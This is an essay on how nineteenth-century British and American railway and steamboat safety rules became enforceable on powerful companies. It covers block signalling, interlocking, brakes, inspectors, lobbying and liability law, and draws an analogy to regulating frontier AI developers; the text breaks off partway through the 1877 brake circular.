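# How railway safety rules came to bind powerful private companies, and what that implies for frontier AI

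## Railway companies, how trains collided, and what makes a rule enforceable

Railway safety law governs how those who build and run railways signal trains, which brakes and couplings they fit, and what they report after an accident. In nineteenth-century Britain and the United States, private companies owned most of the lines, and the biggest were among the largest businesses in either country. The companies employed most of the people who understood the machinery. They also had allies, and often their own directors, in the legislatures that would have to pass any law regulating them. Both countries still adopted safety rules that the companies had to obey, but this took roughly sixty years from the first passenger lines in Britain and closer to seventy in the United States.

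Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), seem to be in a similar position to the railway companies. They are rich, know more about their own systems than any official does, and lobby on the laws that would govern them. In *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself*, Thompson (2025) discussed this comparison with Richard White, a historian of the American transcontinental railways, who credits those companies with creating modern political lobbying. The similarity is only partial, since government loans and land grants launched the transcontinentals, while private money pays for most of the AI build-out. Any lesson therefore has to come from how particular railway rules became binding.

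### Who knew about the dangers

A British railway company needed an Act of Parliament before it could take land for a line, and an American one needed a charter, usually from a state legislature. The first British Acts assumed that the company would supply only the track. *The First Principles of Railway Signalling* (Byles, 1910) explains that the model was the public highway, where anyone could run a coach. That soon proved unworkable on rails, and the companies took over the trains as well. From then on, each company wrote its own timetable and rule book, hired the drivers, maintained the track and was the first to hear when something went wrong.

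Officials had little information of their own. The US federal government published its first railroad accident statistics only in 1889–90, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) relies on a trade paper, the *Railroad Gazette*, for its table of deaths in the 1880s. Even reading the signals took local knowledge, because a disc that meant "all right" on the Great Western Railway meant "danger" on many other British lines. Byles was himself a railway company's signal engineer, and another company's signal engineer wrote his introduction.

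So the companies knew the dangers best. They were less reliable about the remedies, and signalling is a good example.

### How one train ran into another

A train driver can't steer around an obstacle as a ship's captain or a coachman can, so he has to stop, and a heavy train at speed needs a long distance to do that. In the 1830s this was rarely a problem, because trains were few and slow. The companies posted men called policemen at stations and junctions to wave drivers down if something was in the way, and later gave them fixed signals to operate.

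As traffic grew, faster trains began to catch slower ones between stations. The companies' answer was to keep trains apart by the clock. Under this time-interval system a collision could happen as follows:

1. A train passes a station. The policeman sets his signal to danger for a fixed time, say five minutes, then to caution for a further period, then to all-right.
2. Somewhere beyond his sight the train slows down or breaks down.
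3. The policeman, who has no means of knowing this, lets the next train go when the time is up, perhaps with a warning that another is ahead.
4. The guard of the stopped train has to run back along the line with a flag or a lamp, far enough to give the oncoming driver room to stop.
5. If he does not get far enough, the second driver sees the tail of the first train too late.

Everyone may have obeyed the rules up to the moment when the guard runs out of time. Trains can also collide without the first one stopping. If a train running at 20 miles an hour has a five-minute start, it is about 1.7 miles ahead, and a train following at 40 miles an hour will catch it in another five minutes. In 1864 a special train left Ascot five minutes behind the royal train, and further down the line the gap was three minutes. The Board of Trade was the ministry responsible for railway safety, and its inspecting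 officers examined new lines and investigated accidents. One of them, Tyler, had already written in an 1856 accident report that a five-minute interval with five more minutes of caution was inadequate for public safety.

The block system separates trains by distance instead of time. The company divides the line into sections, with a signalman at each end and a telegraph between them. Once a train enters a section, the signalman behind it keeps his signal at danger until the signalman ahead telegraphs that the train has left. A broken-down train keeps its section closed for as long as it stands there, so its safety no longer depends on how fast the guard can run back to warn the next train.

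The block system, which allows only one train at a time into each section of track, dates from about 1850. According to Byles, it was in place on the main lines of the leading companies by about 1870, but covered every passenger line in Great Britain and Ireland only after an Act of 1889. Railway officials had objected that it would hold up traffic, make drivers less careful and create new dangers. Some companies compromised by letting a second train into an occupied section after a delay, and when collisions followed, they blamed the block system. The objection about traffic had some merit while sections ran from one station to the next. Once the companies added intermediate signal boxes and shortened the sections, they found that the line could carry more trains than before.

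The block system depended on the two signalmen understanding each other. At Clayton Tunnel, north of Brighton, a signalman at each end controlled traffic by telegraph. On 25 August 1861, three trains left Brighton within seven minutes. The signal behind the first train failed to go to danger, and the second train ran past it. Its driver glimpsed the signalman's red flag, stopped inside the tunnel and began to back out. The far signalman then telegraphed "train out", meaning the first train. The near signalman thought he meant the second and sent in the third. The collision killed 23 people and injured 176.

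Interlocking deals with a different error, made at junctions and stations. Points are the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. Early railway policemen walked from lever to lever to work them. To save time, a man might clear the signal first, intending to set the points afterwards, and then forget. The train then passed the clear signal and took the wrong track, possibly into the path of another train. An interlocking frame puts all the levers side by side and links them mechanically, so that the signal lever will not move until the points are set correctly and every conflicting signal is at danger. The first such frame was installed at Bricklayers Arms Junction in London in 1856.

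Neither device helps if the driver cannot stop at the signal. On early trains the driver had little braking power and relied on men working hand brakes along the train. A continuous brake lets one person apply the brakes on every vehicle. The American inventor George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869 and later developed an automatic version. Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* explains that in this version compressed air holds the brakes off, and a fall in pressure puts them on. The driver stops the train by letting air out. If the train breaks in two, the pipe parts, the air escapes and both halves stop automatically. This matters most on a hill, where loose carriages can run back into the train behind, as they did at Armagh in 1889.

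After brake trials at Newark in 1875, a British royal commission concluded that a train at 50 miles an hour on level track ought to be able to stop within 275 yards. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a train with the same brake would need about 70 yards at 25 miles an hour and 1,100 at 100. In the collision sequence above, the automatic brake is the last chance to prevent the crash, because it lets the second driver see the first train later and still stop in time.

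### Couplers and car roofs

In the United States, freight crews were most at risk. American railroads carried mainly freight because distances were long and the population was thin. Aldrich points out that freight trains were far more dangerous to work on than passenger trains, because men had to go between moving cars to couple them and ride on top of them to brake them.

The usual coupler was the link and pin. Each car had a socket at its end, an iron loop joined the two sockets, and a pin dropped through each socket held the loop in place. A worker had to stand between the cars as they came together, guide the loop in by hand and get his fingers out in time. Missing fingers were seen as a sign of experience. The automatic coupler that Eli Janney patented in 1873 works like two hands hooking their fingertips together. The cars lock when they touch, so nobody has to stand between them.

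Braking killed more men than coupling did. When the engineer signalled for brakes, brakemen climbed along the car roofs, even in the dark or on ice, to turn a handwheel on each car. Some fell off, and others were struck by low bridges. By Aldrich's figures for 1889, coupling killed 1.73 of every thousand American trainmen, while falls and overhead obstructions killed 3.25. The American death rate from all causes was 8.52 per thousand, exactly double the British rate. Coupling maimed far more men than braking did. *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* (McChord 1913), an address by a member of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC, the federal railroad regulator), reports that coupling accidents killed 433 employees and injured 11,277 in 1893 alone. McDonald reports that in the same year one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died.

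### Friends in the legislature

The remedies for most of this existed well before the law required them, and the companies were well placed to argue about the law. Contemporaries in Britain called the MPs who were directors or senior officers of railway companies "the railway interest". The historian Geoffrey Alderman found that between 106 and 132 of about 640 MPs held railway directorships in 1868–79, up to a fifth of the House of Commons. The number fell to between 34 and 50 in the 1900s.

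These counts depend on method. Alderman gives 86 MPs for 1847, but *Railway Directors in Parliament* (2012) finds 60 and argues that he must have counted directorships rather than people. That method would count George Hudson, the best-known railway promoter of the 1840s, five times, because he chaired four companies and sat on the board of a fifth. It is unclear whether the later figures are inflated in the same way. As a rough check, The Spectator's survey *The House of Commons* (February 1866) lists 120 members who helped run railways, down from about 150 in the previous Parliament. The London and North-Western and the Great Western each had seven directors in the House.

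Railway directors made up a fifth of the Commons, too few to carry a vote alone, and rival companies often wanted opposite things. But parties frequently let members vote as they liked on railway questions, and many other MPs owned railway shares. Howell concludes in *Lib-Lab Moment* that the directors' presence influenced both the debates and the ministers' replies.

American railroad companies sought influence through free travel, retained lawyers and the state legislatures. In 1884 the Union Pacific was giving politicians and others more than $20,000 worth of passes a week. *The Heart of the Railroad Problem* (Parsons, 1906) prints the reply that one Illinois legislator got when he asked for his annual pass. The company asked why it should favour him this year when he had voted against a bill in which it had a direct interest. Parsons was campaigning against the railroads and left out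 the names. His evidence also suggests that officials put pressure on the railroads. He reprints testimony that A. B. Stickney, a railroad president, gave to the United States Industrial Commission about the president of another line, who refused a sheriff a pass and later found his superintendent, general freight agent and general manager all stuck on a jury for about two weeks. An unnamed railroad man quoted in Debs's *Legislation, Law, and Free Transportation on Railroads* made the same complaint in 1886, saying that legislators and judges held "the first mortgage" on his line.

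The case of John M. Thurston, general counsel of the Union Pacific, is better documented. State legislatures chose US senators at the time, and in January 1895 the Republican majority in Nebraska's legislature chose Thurston, after a campaign against the anti-railroad Democrat William Jennings Bryan. According to Thomas (2007), in *William Jennings Bryan, the Railroads, and the Politics of "Workingmen"*, Thurston promised federal supervision of railroad rates and said he had left the company when he became a candidate. By then, the Republican editor of the *Omaha Bee* had quit the party's national committee, accusing Nebraska's Republicans of selling out to corporate interests.

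### What makes a rule enforceable

Companies with this much knowledge and influence could easily treat a statute as advice. A rule is enforceable if it sets a specific duty, an outsider can detect a breach, breaking it costs the company more than obeying it, and the company cannot put off compliance indefinitely. A rule that fails any one of these tests is unlikely to change the company's behavior much.

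Vague wording is the simplest way for a rule to fail. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which made automatic couplers and power brakes compulsory on American interstate trains, required a "sufficient" number of cars to have working brakes. McChord reports that this proved "too indefinite to be enforceable", and Congress changed the requirement to at least 50 per cent of the cars in a train.

The five-minute rule was specific, but once the second train had gone, nobody could tell whether the signalman had waited five minutes or three. Equipment is easier to check, because a broken coupler stays broken until someone repairs it. In *Chicago, B. & Q. R. v. United States* (1913), the government won a $100 judgment by proving that a single car had crossed the Missouri River at Kansas City with a defective coupler.

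The law fined railroads $100 for every offence, which was not much to a large company. The deterrent effect of a fine depends on its size multiplied by the chance of paying it. If inspectors find one breach in fifty, a $100 fine costs the company an average of $2 per breach, so the fine alone would not justify a repair that costs more than that. Damages to the injured and lost traffic can add to the cost of a breach.

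Delay is harder to judge, because fitting more than a million cars with new equipment takes years. The companies twice obtained extensions that moved the 1893 Act's deadline for brakes and couplers, from January 1898 to August 1900 in all. The duty then took full effect.

Four mechanisms might have produced rules of this kind. Accident investigation can identify the cause of a disaster and a specific remedy for legislators to write into law. Device mandates regulate the equipment on a train or in a signal box instead of what people do, and an inspector can see whether the equipment is there. Liability, the duty to pay for harm, can make an accident more expensive than preventing it, even without an inspector, provided the courts will award the money. Public outrage makes it politically risky for legislators to side with the companies. It is difficult to divide the credit among the four because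 a bad enough collision could bring an official report, several lawsuits and a demand for new brakes within the same few months.

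## 1830–1870: inspectors without power to give orders, and courts that favoured employers

Britain began investigating railway accidents nearly fifty years before Parliament made the companies install block signals and continuous brakes. The *Railway Regulation Act 1840* required a company to give the Board of Trade a month's notice before opening a line. The Board could also order every company to report accidents that had injured anyone. A company that opened a line without notice, or wilfully withheld its reports, forfeited £20 a day. The Board could send inspectors to examine any line and its stations and engines, but could not appoint anyone who had been a railway director or officer within the past year.

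The inspectors' first investigation was at Howden in Yorkshire. On 7 August 1840, three days before the Act became law, a large casting fell from a wagon there and derailed a passenger train, killing five people. The inspectors could report on such accidents, but they could not make a company change anything, or even stop an unsafe line from opening if the company had given its month's notice. The Board could veto the bye-laws that companies imposed on passengers and other outsiders, but not the rules for drivers and signalmen, on which preventing collisions depended.

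After a run of accidents in the autumn of 1840, the government asked for wide discretionary powers over railway management, but a parliamentary committee advised against them. William Gladstone, then vice-president of the Board of Trade, introduced a narrower bill in February 1842. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he argued that public opinion would make directors more careful than licences or government control would. Thomas Wakley, an MP and coroner, replied that railway proprietors had too much influence in the House for a stronger bill to pass. He expected that to change once three or four lords had died in an accident. The prime minister, Robert Peel, said that no such influence could stand against reason.

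Some evidence supported Gladstone. An official report of that month, extracted in The Peel Web's *Railway accidents*, records 17 collisions in which one train overtook another in the eight months to April 1841, and five in the following nine months. The Board's officers credited much of the fall to their own advice on fixed signals, tail lamps and timetables. They were judging their own work over a short period, but the fall was in the type of collision that the advice was meant to prevent.

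### Permission to open a line

The UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act, 1842* gave the Board one real power over the companies. The Board could postpone the opening of a new line if an inspector reported that incomplete works or insufficient arrangements for running it would endanger the public. Each postponement lasted up to a month, and the Board could renew it after every further inspection. A company that opened the line anyway forfeited £20 a day.

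Anyone could see whether trains were running, so a breach was easy to detect. The penalty of £20 a day looks low, since a busy line could presumably earn far more. Even so, the Board used the power often. Galton's *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade*, the Board's railway report for 1858, lists nearly forty stretches of new line whose opening the Board had postponed. Five belonged to the London and North-Western, one of the companies with the most directors in the Commons.

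The power also gave inspectors something to bargain with. In 1858, after the Board had held up a single-track line from Comber to Ballynahinch in Ireland, Tyler got the company to promise in writing that it would never have more than one engine on the line at a time, or two coupled together in one train. This limited the line to one train at a time, so that trains could not collide.

### Torksey viaduct

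An inspector had to be confident that he understood a line better than the engineer who had built it before he could refuse to approve it. The inspectors were army officers from the Royal Engineers, and their record was mixed. In June 1846 the inspector-general, Charles Pasley, approved the North British Railway's line from Edinburgh to Berwick. Heavy rain that September put nineteen miles of it out of use, and Pasley lost his post in a reorganisation two months later.

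At Torksey, on the border of Nottinghamshire and Lincolnshire, an inspector erred in the other direction. The Manchester, Sheffield and Lincolnshire Railway had crossed the River Trent with two 130-foot spans of wrought-iron box girder, a design so new that hardly anyone had experience of it. Rail Engineer reports that on 21 December 1849 Captain Lintorn Simmons had four locomotives driven onto one span and measured a sag of almost 1¼ inches. That was more than he had expected, and he also disliked the riveting, so he refused approval until the company strengthened the bridge.

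John Fowler, the bridge's engineer, pointed out that Simmons had assumed the locomotives weighed 80 tons when they weighed 148. Simmons redid the calculations but did not change his mind. When asked what would satisfy him, he set a limit of five tons per square inch on the top plate, with a total load of 400 tons on the span.

Fowler then found that Simmons had made a larger mistake by treating each span as a separate beam, when the girders ran continuously over the pier in the middle of the river. When a train loads one span of a continuous girder, the other span resists, so the loaded span bends less. Two other engineers, William Pole and Charles Wild, calculated that each 130-foot span behaved like a separate beam of about 108 feet. On that basis, the stress under Simmons's own test load was about 4.6 tons per square inch, within his limit. On 26 March 1850, with Simmons watching, they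 loaded a span with 144 tons of wagons and measured the sag every ten feet. Every reading was within 0.13 inches of their prediction.

By this time the Institution of Civil Engineers had taken Fowler's side, and the inspectors were threatened with a parliamentary inquiry if they kept refusing. The Commissioners of Railways, who held the Board's railway powers until the UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act, 1851* returned them, gave way. According to Grace's Guide's *Torksey Viaduct*, they let the company use the bridge at its own risk. Historic England's *Torksey Viaduct over River Trent* dates the opening to April 1850, so the refusal had delayed the company by about four months.

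The regulator did come under pressure at Torksey, but Simmons seems to have been wrong about the engineering, so this was not simply a case of a powerful company overruling a regulator. Rail Engineer hints that the stiffening of the main spans in 1897 proved him right, but that work came after 47 years of use, and Grace's Guide attributes earlier strengthening, in 1877, to heavier traffic.

As a result, the Board of Trade decided that its inspectors should check new works against rules established by experience and leave novel designs to the engineers. Inspectors could therefore refuse a line for a familiar fault, but they gave the least scrutiny to the newest structures, which were the least understood. The Board still defended itself with this policy after the Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879, when critics asked why an inspector had passed it.

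### Advice about a working line

Once a line was open, the Board could only advise. Even its accident inquiries had no clear legal basis. According to Hansard, a minister told the Commons in February 1861 that the Board made these inquiries "on sufferance" and that the companies had shown no reluctance to give information.

In 1858 a select committee concluded that the Board should ask Parliament for more power, even though at least six of the committee's eleven members had direct connections with railway companies. The committee wanted the Board to have a legal right to investigate accidents, and it wanted a means of communication between guard and driver to be compulsory. It also praised the telegraph as a way to make sure the line was clear before a train left, but it did not ask for a law requiring its use.

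The committee's chairman, George Bentinck, asked the Commons to act on this in March 1861. The debate in Hansard contains most of the arguments the two sides used for the next decade. The President of the Board of Trade, Thomas Milner Gibson, did not want the extra powers. He read out the casualties for passenger trains in 1856–60, which total 88 passengers killed and 2,173 injured, or about one death for every eight million journeys. Bentinck thought this a poor argument, because if the companies could prevent some of those deaths cheaply, it did not matter how many other people had travelled safely.

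Even the first inspector-general of railways, by then an MP, said that directors would manage the lines better than the government would. He recalled that the companies had laughed at him when he proposed an interval of fifteen minutes between trains. William Jackson, a railway man of twenty-five years' experience, called government interference a nuisance but wanted it to be effective if it existed at all. He complained that the government moved inspectors to other posts as soon as they had learned the work. One had gone to build barracks and his successor to China.

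Several large companies adopted guard-to-driver communication though no law required it, and the London and North-Western was extending the telegraph along its lines. But progress depended on each company's willingness. Hansard shows that the government again declined to seek powers of investigation in February 1865, and that a month later Bentinck told the House that almost none of his committee's recommendations had taken effect.

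### Walton Junction and the dispute among the inspectors

On 29 June 1867 a collision at Walton Junction, near Warrington, killed eight people. Tyler had investigated a fatal 1862 accident at the same junction and recommended changes, but the company had not made them. Colonel William Yolland, who investigated the 1867 collision, said that if the company had made them, the collision could not have happened unless the passenger train's driver disobeyed the signals.

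Yolland's report attacked the whole system. He doubted whether the inquiries were worth continuing, since the Board could not act on their findings. Nobody had been held responsible for neglecting Tyler's advice. The only person facing punishment was a signalman with thirty years' service, who was about to stand trial for manslaughter. A small outlay would have prevented his mistake and saved the company a much larger sum in compensation.

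Tyler, whose advice the company had ignored, still disagreed with Yolland about the remedy. He thought that powers to order changes would confuse the clear arrangement that made companies alone responsible for their passengers' safety. Ministers agreed. Stephen Cave, the vice-president of the Board, told the Commons in July 1867 that compulsion would shift responsibility from the company to the government. According to Hansard, he also suggested that a jury might some day convict a company's managers of manslaughter if they had deliberately neglected an inspector's advice.

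Tyler's argument had substance, even if it also reflected a wish to avoid work. In the 1861 debate, the chairman of the North Eastern Railway had explained how the shift might happen. If Parliament prescribed a particular device, juries and inspectors would ask whether it was in working order and would look less closely at the rest of the company's management. Another speaker feared that a company would ask for lower damages because its guard had pulled the prescribed bell. Officials' experience also supports Tyler, since Pasley and later the inspector of the Tay Bridge were blamed for works they had approved.

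Walton Junction is a problem for this view, though. Responsibility was supposed to lie with the company, but in the criminal courts it had fallen on a signalman. By saying "some day", Cave conceded that no jury had yet held the managers responsible. An order also need not excuse the company that receives it. The Commissioners had let Torksey open at the company's risk, and Parliament could have legislated that obeying an inspector was no defence to a claim for damages. Nor would an inspector who required interlocked signals at one junction be running the railway.

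Yolland overstated his case when he questioned whether the inquiries were any use. The collision figures for 1841 suggest that advice sometimes worked, and the leading companies adopted the block system well before any law required it. Inquiries could also show Parliament which precautions to require. But five years of inaction at one junction is good evidence that they could not make an unwilling company act.

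Tyler later lost confidence in the companies. In December 1872 The Spectator reported a memorandum in which he called for the state to take over every railway in the United Kingdom, arguing that it could not effectively control private companies. An Act of 1871 had strengthened the inspectors' powers of inquiry, but Parliament did not give the Board the power to order the main safety measures on working lines until 1889.

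### What passengers could claim

Inspectors couldn't compel a company to act, but the cost of accidents might. In the 1830s the law made this unlikely when the victim died. An injured passenger could sue, but his right to sue ended when he died and his family got nothing, so a company could owe less for killing a passenger than for seriously injuring one.

Coroners' juries had one old remedy, the deodand. An object that had caused a death was forfeit to the Crown, but in practice the jury set a price on it and the owner paid that instead. For centuries the object had usually been a cart or a horse, but now it could be a locomotive. On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western train ran into a landslip at Sonning, killing at least eight people in open trucks, and a jury set a deodand of £1,000. The money did not go to the families. In the debate on Gladstone's bill, Colonel Sibthorp, who opposed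 all railways, complained that even this amount was no recompense to the relatives.

In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and passed the Fatal Accidents Act, often called Lord Campbell's Act, which let the close family of a person killed through negligence sue for their financial loss. Ministers afterwards treated this Act as the main safeguard for the travelling public. Milner Gibson cited it in 1861 as a reason the Board needed no new powers.

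He also read out what nine companies had paid for accidents in the ten years before the 1858 committee sat. The total was £331,000, with the South-Eastern paying the most at £61,000. Together the nine paid about £33,000 a year, slightly less than the average cost of building one mile of British railway, which Galton's report puts at £34,243. Edwin James, an MP and barrister who had argued such cases, said the list did not include half of what some companies had really paid. Even doubled, the total was small for businesses of this size.

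A single accident could still be expensive. One railway director in the debate put the cost at between £10,000 and £60,000, and Joseph Paxton, another director, knew of £20,000 spent on compensation alone. A company comparing that risk with the certain expense of new signalling might still decide to wait. In a report that the Board of Trade published in 1864, Yolland wrote that companies would generally rather risk lives and pay compensation than pay to change an established system. But at Walton Junction, by his own account, the change would have been cheap and the compensation was large, so weighing costs cannot explain every case. Some companies seem not to have acted on what their own accidents had cost them.

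James described two trials that show how unevenly the courts put pressure on railway companies. In the first, a passenger sued after a train left a station with its carriages joined only by a hook. The passenger won, and within a day the company ordered that no train should leave without coupling chains. The second trial followed seven deaths on the Eastern Counties Railway, which the Board's inspectors blamed on a lack of brake power at the rear of the train. The company's engineers spent two days telling the jury that such brakes were unnecessary, and the company won. A few days later it ordered brakes at the rear of every train. James was not neutral, and another MP said that both stories showed companies adopting a precaution as soon as experience proved its value. But the second company changed its rule after it had avoided paying, and the jury had to settle a technical question on which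 most of the available experts worked for railways.

### Why workers recovered little

Railway workers were in a much weaker position than passengers. Their legal difficulties began with *Priestley v Fowler* (1837). Charles Priestley, a butcher's servant, broke his thigh when an overloaded van gave way under him, and a jury awarded him £100 against his master. The Court of Exchequer overturned the award. Lord Abinger, the presiding judge, worried about how far such claims might extend, and held that a servant who thought a job unsafe could decline it. Later judges treated the case as the source of the fellow-servant rule, under which an employer did not owe a worker damages for injuries caused by a fellow worker.

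*Farwell v Boston and Worcester* (1842) brought the fellow-servant rule to American railroads in its most influential form. Nicholas Farwell, an engine driver earning two dollars a day, lost his right hand when his train derailed because another employee had set a switch wrongly. A passenger hurt in the same derailment could have sued the company for the switchman's carelessness, but Farwell could not. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts argued mainly that wages for dangerous work already included payment for the danger, and that the rule would make the railroad safer because workers were well placed to watch one another and report carelessness.

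Farwell's lawyer had pointed out that a driver and a switchman worked in different departments, but Shaw did not think this mattered. It is hard to see how a driver approaching a switch at speed could supervise the man who had set it. The argument about wages depends on workers knowing the risks and having other jobs to go to. If they do, dangerous companies must pay more to attract them, and so have a reason to become safer. But workers had little information about the risks. The Board reported 28 company servants killed in its 1841 return, and warned that the figure was incomplete because it had not asked companies to report accidents that didn't endanger the public.

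The English courts applied the rule to railways in 1850, in *Hutchinson v York, Newcastle and Berwick Railway*, after a collision between two of the company's trains killed one of its employees. His family could not use the Fatal Accidents Act either, because it allowed a claim only where the dead man could have sued had he lived. Companies could also rely on assumption of risk, the defence that a worker who knew of a danger and stayed on had accepted it. Because of the rule and this defence, companies paid little for most deaths among their staff. Legislatures did not begin to change this seriously until 1880.

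### American commissions and the steamboat laws

American states started supervising railroads about as early as Britain did, but with even less authority. Rhode Island appointed railroad commissioners in 1839 and New Hampshire in 1844. Connecticut set up a commission in 1853, after a train ran through an open drawbridge at Norwalk and killed more than forty people. These commissions could generally inspect lines, ask for information and report to the legislature, but could order very little. They were also easy to abolish, and New York's board, created in 1855, lasted only two years. Massachusetts founded the best-known of the advisory commissions in 1869.

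Congress did not regulate railroad safety in this period, but it did regulate privately owned steamboats. By one estimate, steamboat boiler explosions killed more than 3,000 people between 1816 and 1848. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, trace the two federal laws that followed and try to measure their effects. An explosion on the *Helen McGregor* in 1830 led the government to pay for experiments on boilers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. A safety bill failed in 1832. In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed its first safety law that year.

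The 1838 law required boiler inspections twice a year but did not specify what the inspector should test. He lived on the $5 fee the boat's owner paid for each inspection, so he had little reason to be strict. Langlois and colleagues call the system "rather toothless" and say that many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few people sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay a judgment.

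The 1852 law was far more specific:

- Inspectors had to fill each boiler with water once a year and pump it to one and a half times its working pressure, which could never exceed 110 pounds per square inch.
- Every boat needed an adequate water supply to its boilers and a safety valve in a locked case, so that the crew could not hold it shut.
- Boilermakers had to use iron plate stamped with its quality.
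- Engineers and pilots needed a federal licence, and inspectors could order changes to a boat at any time.

A new federal inspection service carried this out. Boats without passengers stayed under the old system for many years, so their crews got less protection.

Langlois and colleagues compared explosions per mile travelled by passengers and crew on the western rivers before and after each law, allowing for the existing trend, the age of the boats and crowding. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 law, but the rate fell sharply after 1852. From the earlier trend, they projected 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, but the actual rate was 2.2. Over 1853–60, the actual rate was a little over a third of the projected one.

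This probably overstates what the law did. The rate had already fallen from about 80 in 1825 to under 6 in 1851, and pumps that kept boilers supplied with water while a boat was docked came into wide use shortly before the law. There is still a drop if the change is assumed to start in 1854 or 1856, though it is less clear. It is still striking that the law with definite tests coincided with a large improvement and the vague one with none.

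Owners helped shape the 1852 law. Eastern owners tended to oppose legislation, but western ones wanted the government to pay for inspections, and owners also pressed for licensing. In a kind of exchange, they got rid of the clause that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

This did not mean Congress was ready to do the same to the railroads. Congress had well-established authority over navigation between states, but railroad companies held their charters from the states. Steamboat owners were also much weaker opponents than the railroad companies. As late as 1860, corporations owned only 6.5 per cent of the western boats, and most of the others each belonged to one person or a group of two to four.

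## Britain, 1871–1889: from published reports to compulsory signals and brakes

The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* (Irish Statute Book) gave inspectors the power to investigate British railway companies, but the companies could still ignore their advice. An inspector could enter any part of a railway, summon anyone who managed it or worked for it, and demand any documents he thought important. A witness who failed to appear risked a £10 penalty, and anyone who withheld a document risked £10 a day. After a serious accident, the Board of Trade could order a hearing in open court, with evidence given on oath. The Board also had to publish every accident report.

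However, the section on appointing inspectors ended with a proviso that none of them "shall exercise any powers of interference in the affairs of any company". The Act gave a firm legal basis to the inquiries that Yolland had doubted and Tyler had defended, but left them advisory.

The Act did extend the Board's one real power. Since 1842 the Board had been able to postpone the opening of a new line, and it could now do the same for a new station, junction or level crossing on an existing passenger railway. A company therefore had to satisfy an inspector if it rebuilt a junction, but not if it left a dangerous old one alone, as at Walton Junction.

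### Compulsory progress reports

Parliament next tried public reporting. Earl De La Warr, the peer who pressed hardest on railway safety in these years, introduced a Bill on the block system and interlocking. According to Hansard, a select committee recommended that companies instead report their progress regularly. This led to the *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, &c.) 1873*, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book.

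Every February each company had to fill in two forms. On the first it stated how many junctions, sidings and crossovers it had on its passenger lines, and how many of these did and did not have their points and signals interlocked as the inspecting officers required. On the second it gave the mileage it worked under the absolute block system and under the permissive block system, which let a second train follow into an occupied section. A company that failed to file forfeited up to £5 a day, but companies did not have to interlock their points and signals.

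Progress was still fast. Hansard records the figures Lord Henniker gave for the Board in the Lords in April 1878. In 1873 ten of the principal companies had interlocked between 29 and 40 per cent of their points. By 1876 the same companies had interlocked 75 per cent, on a larger network, and the London, Brighton and South Coast and the London, Chatham and Dover had finished. Henniker said the figures for the block system were equally satisfactory but did not quote them. Train accidents fell from 251 in 1873 to 182 in 1877, while passenger journeys rose from 455 million in 1873 to 538 million in 1876.

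Henniker credited the returns, but they were probably not the only cause. He gave no figures from before 1873, so interlocking may already have been spreading, and the 1871 Act required companies to interlock any new junction they built. The accident figures suggest that the equipment worked. In an 1879 debate recorded in Hansard, the MP Arthur Peel pointed out that over six years accidents from defective points and signals had fallen greatly, while accidents from poor brakes had increased.

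### The Newark trials

On Christmas Eve 1874, a wheel failed on a crowded Great Western train at Shipton-on-Cherwell, near Oxford. The train left the rails and 34 people died. The Catskill Archive's *The Battle of the Brakes*, an 1879 chapter by the Massachusetts railroad commissioner Charles Francis Adams, quotes the official report's conclusion that continuous brakes could have stopped the train without any casualty. Instead, it ran on for about 900 yards.

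A Royal Commission on Railway Accidents, appointed that year, investigated brakes. In June 1875 it had several leading companies bring trains to a stretch of line near Newark to test them. Two engineers supervised, helped by a detachment of Royal Engineers. Each brake had its own train of a locomotive and thirteen carriages. Adams counts eight brakes, three of them American, and about seventy runs over six working days.

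The first runs used only hand brakes, as most British trains still did. The trains, travelling at an average of 47 miles an hour, took 1,120 yards to stop, nearly two-thirds of a mile. T. E. Harrison, an engineer on the Commission, later wrote that railway officials "were not prepared for this result". Despite their expertise, the companies had not measured the stopping distance. Some general managers had thought trains could easily stop in 200 or 400 yards, and the drivers and guards who gave evidence had only been guessing.

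The best continuous brake did about four times better than hand brakes. A Midland train of more than 200 tons, fitted with Westinghouse's air brake, stopped from 51½ miles an hour in 275 yards and 18 seconds. After this, it was hard to argue that hand brakes were good enough for an express.

The trials did not lead to quick action and may have delayed it for a time. Eleven months later the Commission had still published nothing about them, and a speaker in the Lords said the companies could hardly be expected to act until it reported, according to Hansard. The report, published early in 1877, recommended that the law require every train to have enough brake power to stop within 500 yards in all circumstances. Harrison explained that the figure allowed for bad weather, slippery rails and steep gradients.

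The commissioners asked about 40,000 questions but were badly divided. Only four signed the report without comment. De La Warr, who chaired the Commission, wrote a separate report, and another member refused to sign anything. According to Hansard, Viscount Bury told the Lords in April 1877 that the report contradicted itself by first calling it unwise for Parliament to interfere in the details of railway management and then making a series of recommendations that did so. Bury wanted companies to keep "undivided responsibility" for safety. He also argued that the danger was small, since train accidents had killed 155 passengers in 1872–75, or about one for every twelve million journeys, compared with about one for every eight million in 1856–60.

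The government rejected the 500-yard rule for a more practical reason. Henniker did not think the Board could take responsibility for ensuring that every passenger train in the country met it in all conditions. The objection was fair, because an inspector can only check a stopping distance by running the train, and the distance changes with the weather and the load. It is much easier to check whether a brake goes on when someone disconnects the pipe.

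### The battle of the brakes

The Board took the second approach. On 30 August 1877 it sent the companies a circular listing the features of a good brake, which Hansard reproduces. The brake had to:

- stop trains efficiently, act instantaneously and be easy for drivers or guards to apply;
- apply itself instantly in an accident;
- work on the engine and every vehicle;
- be in regular daily use; and
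- be made of durable materials.

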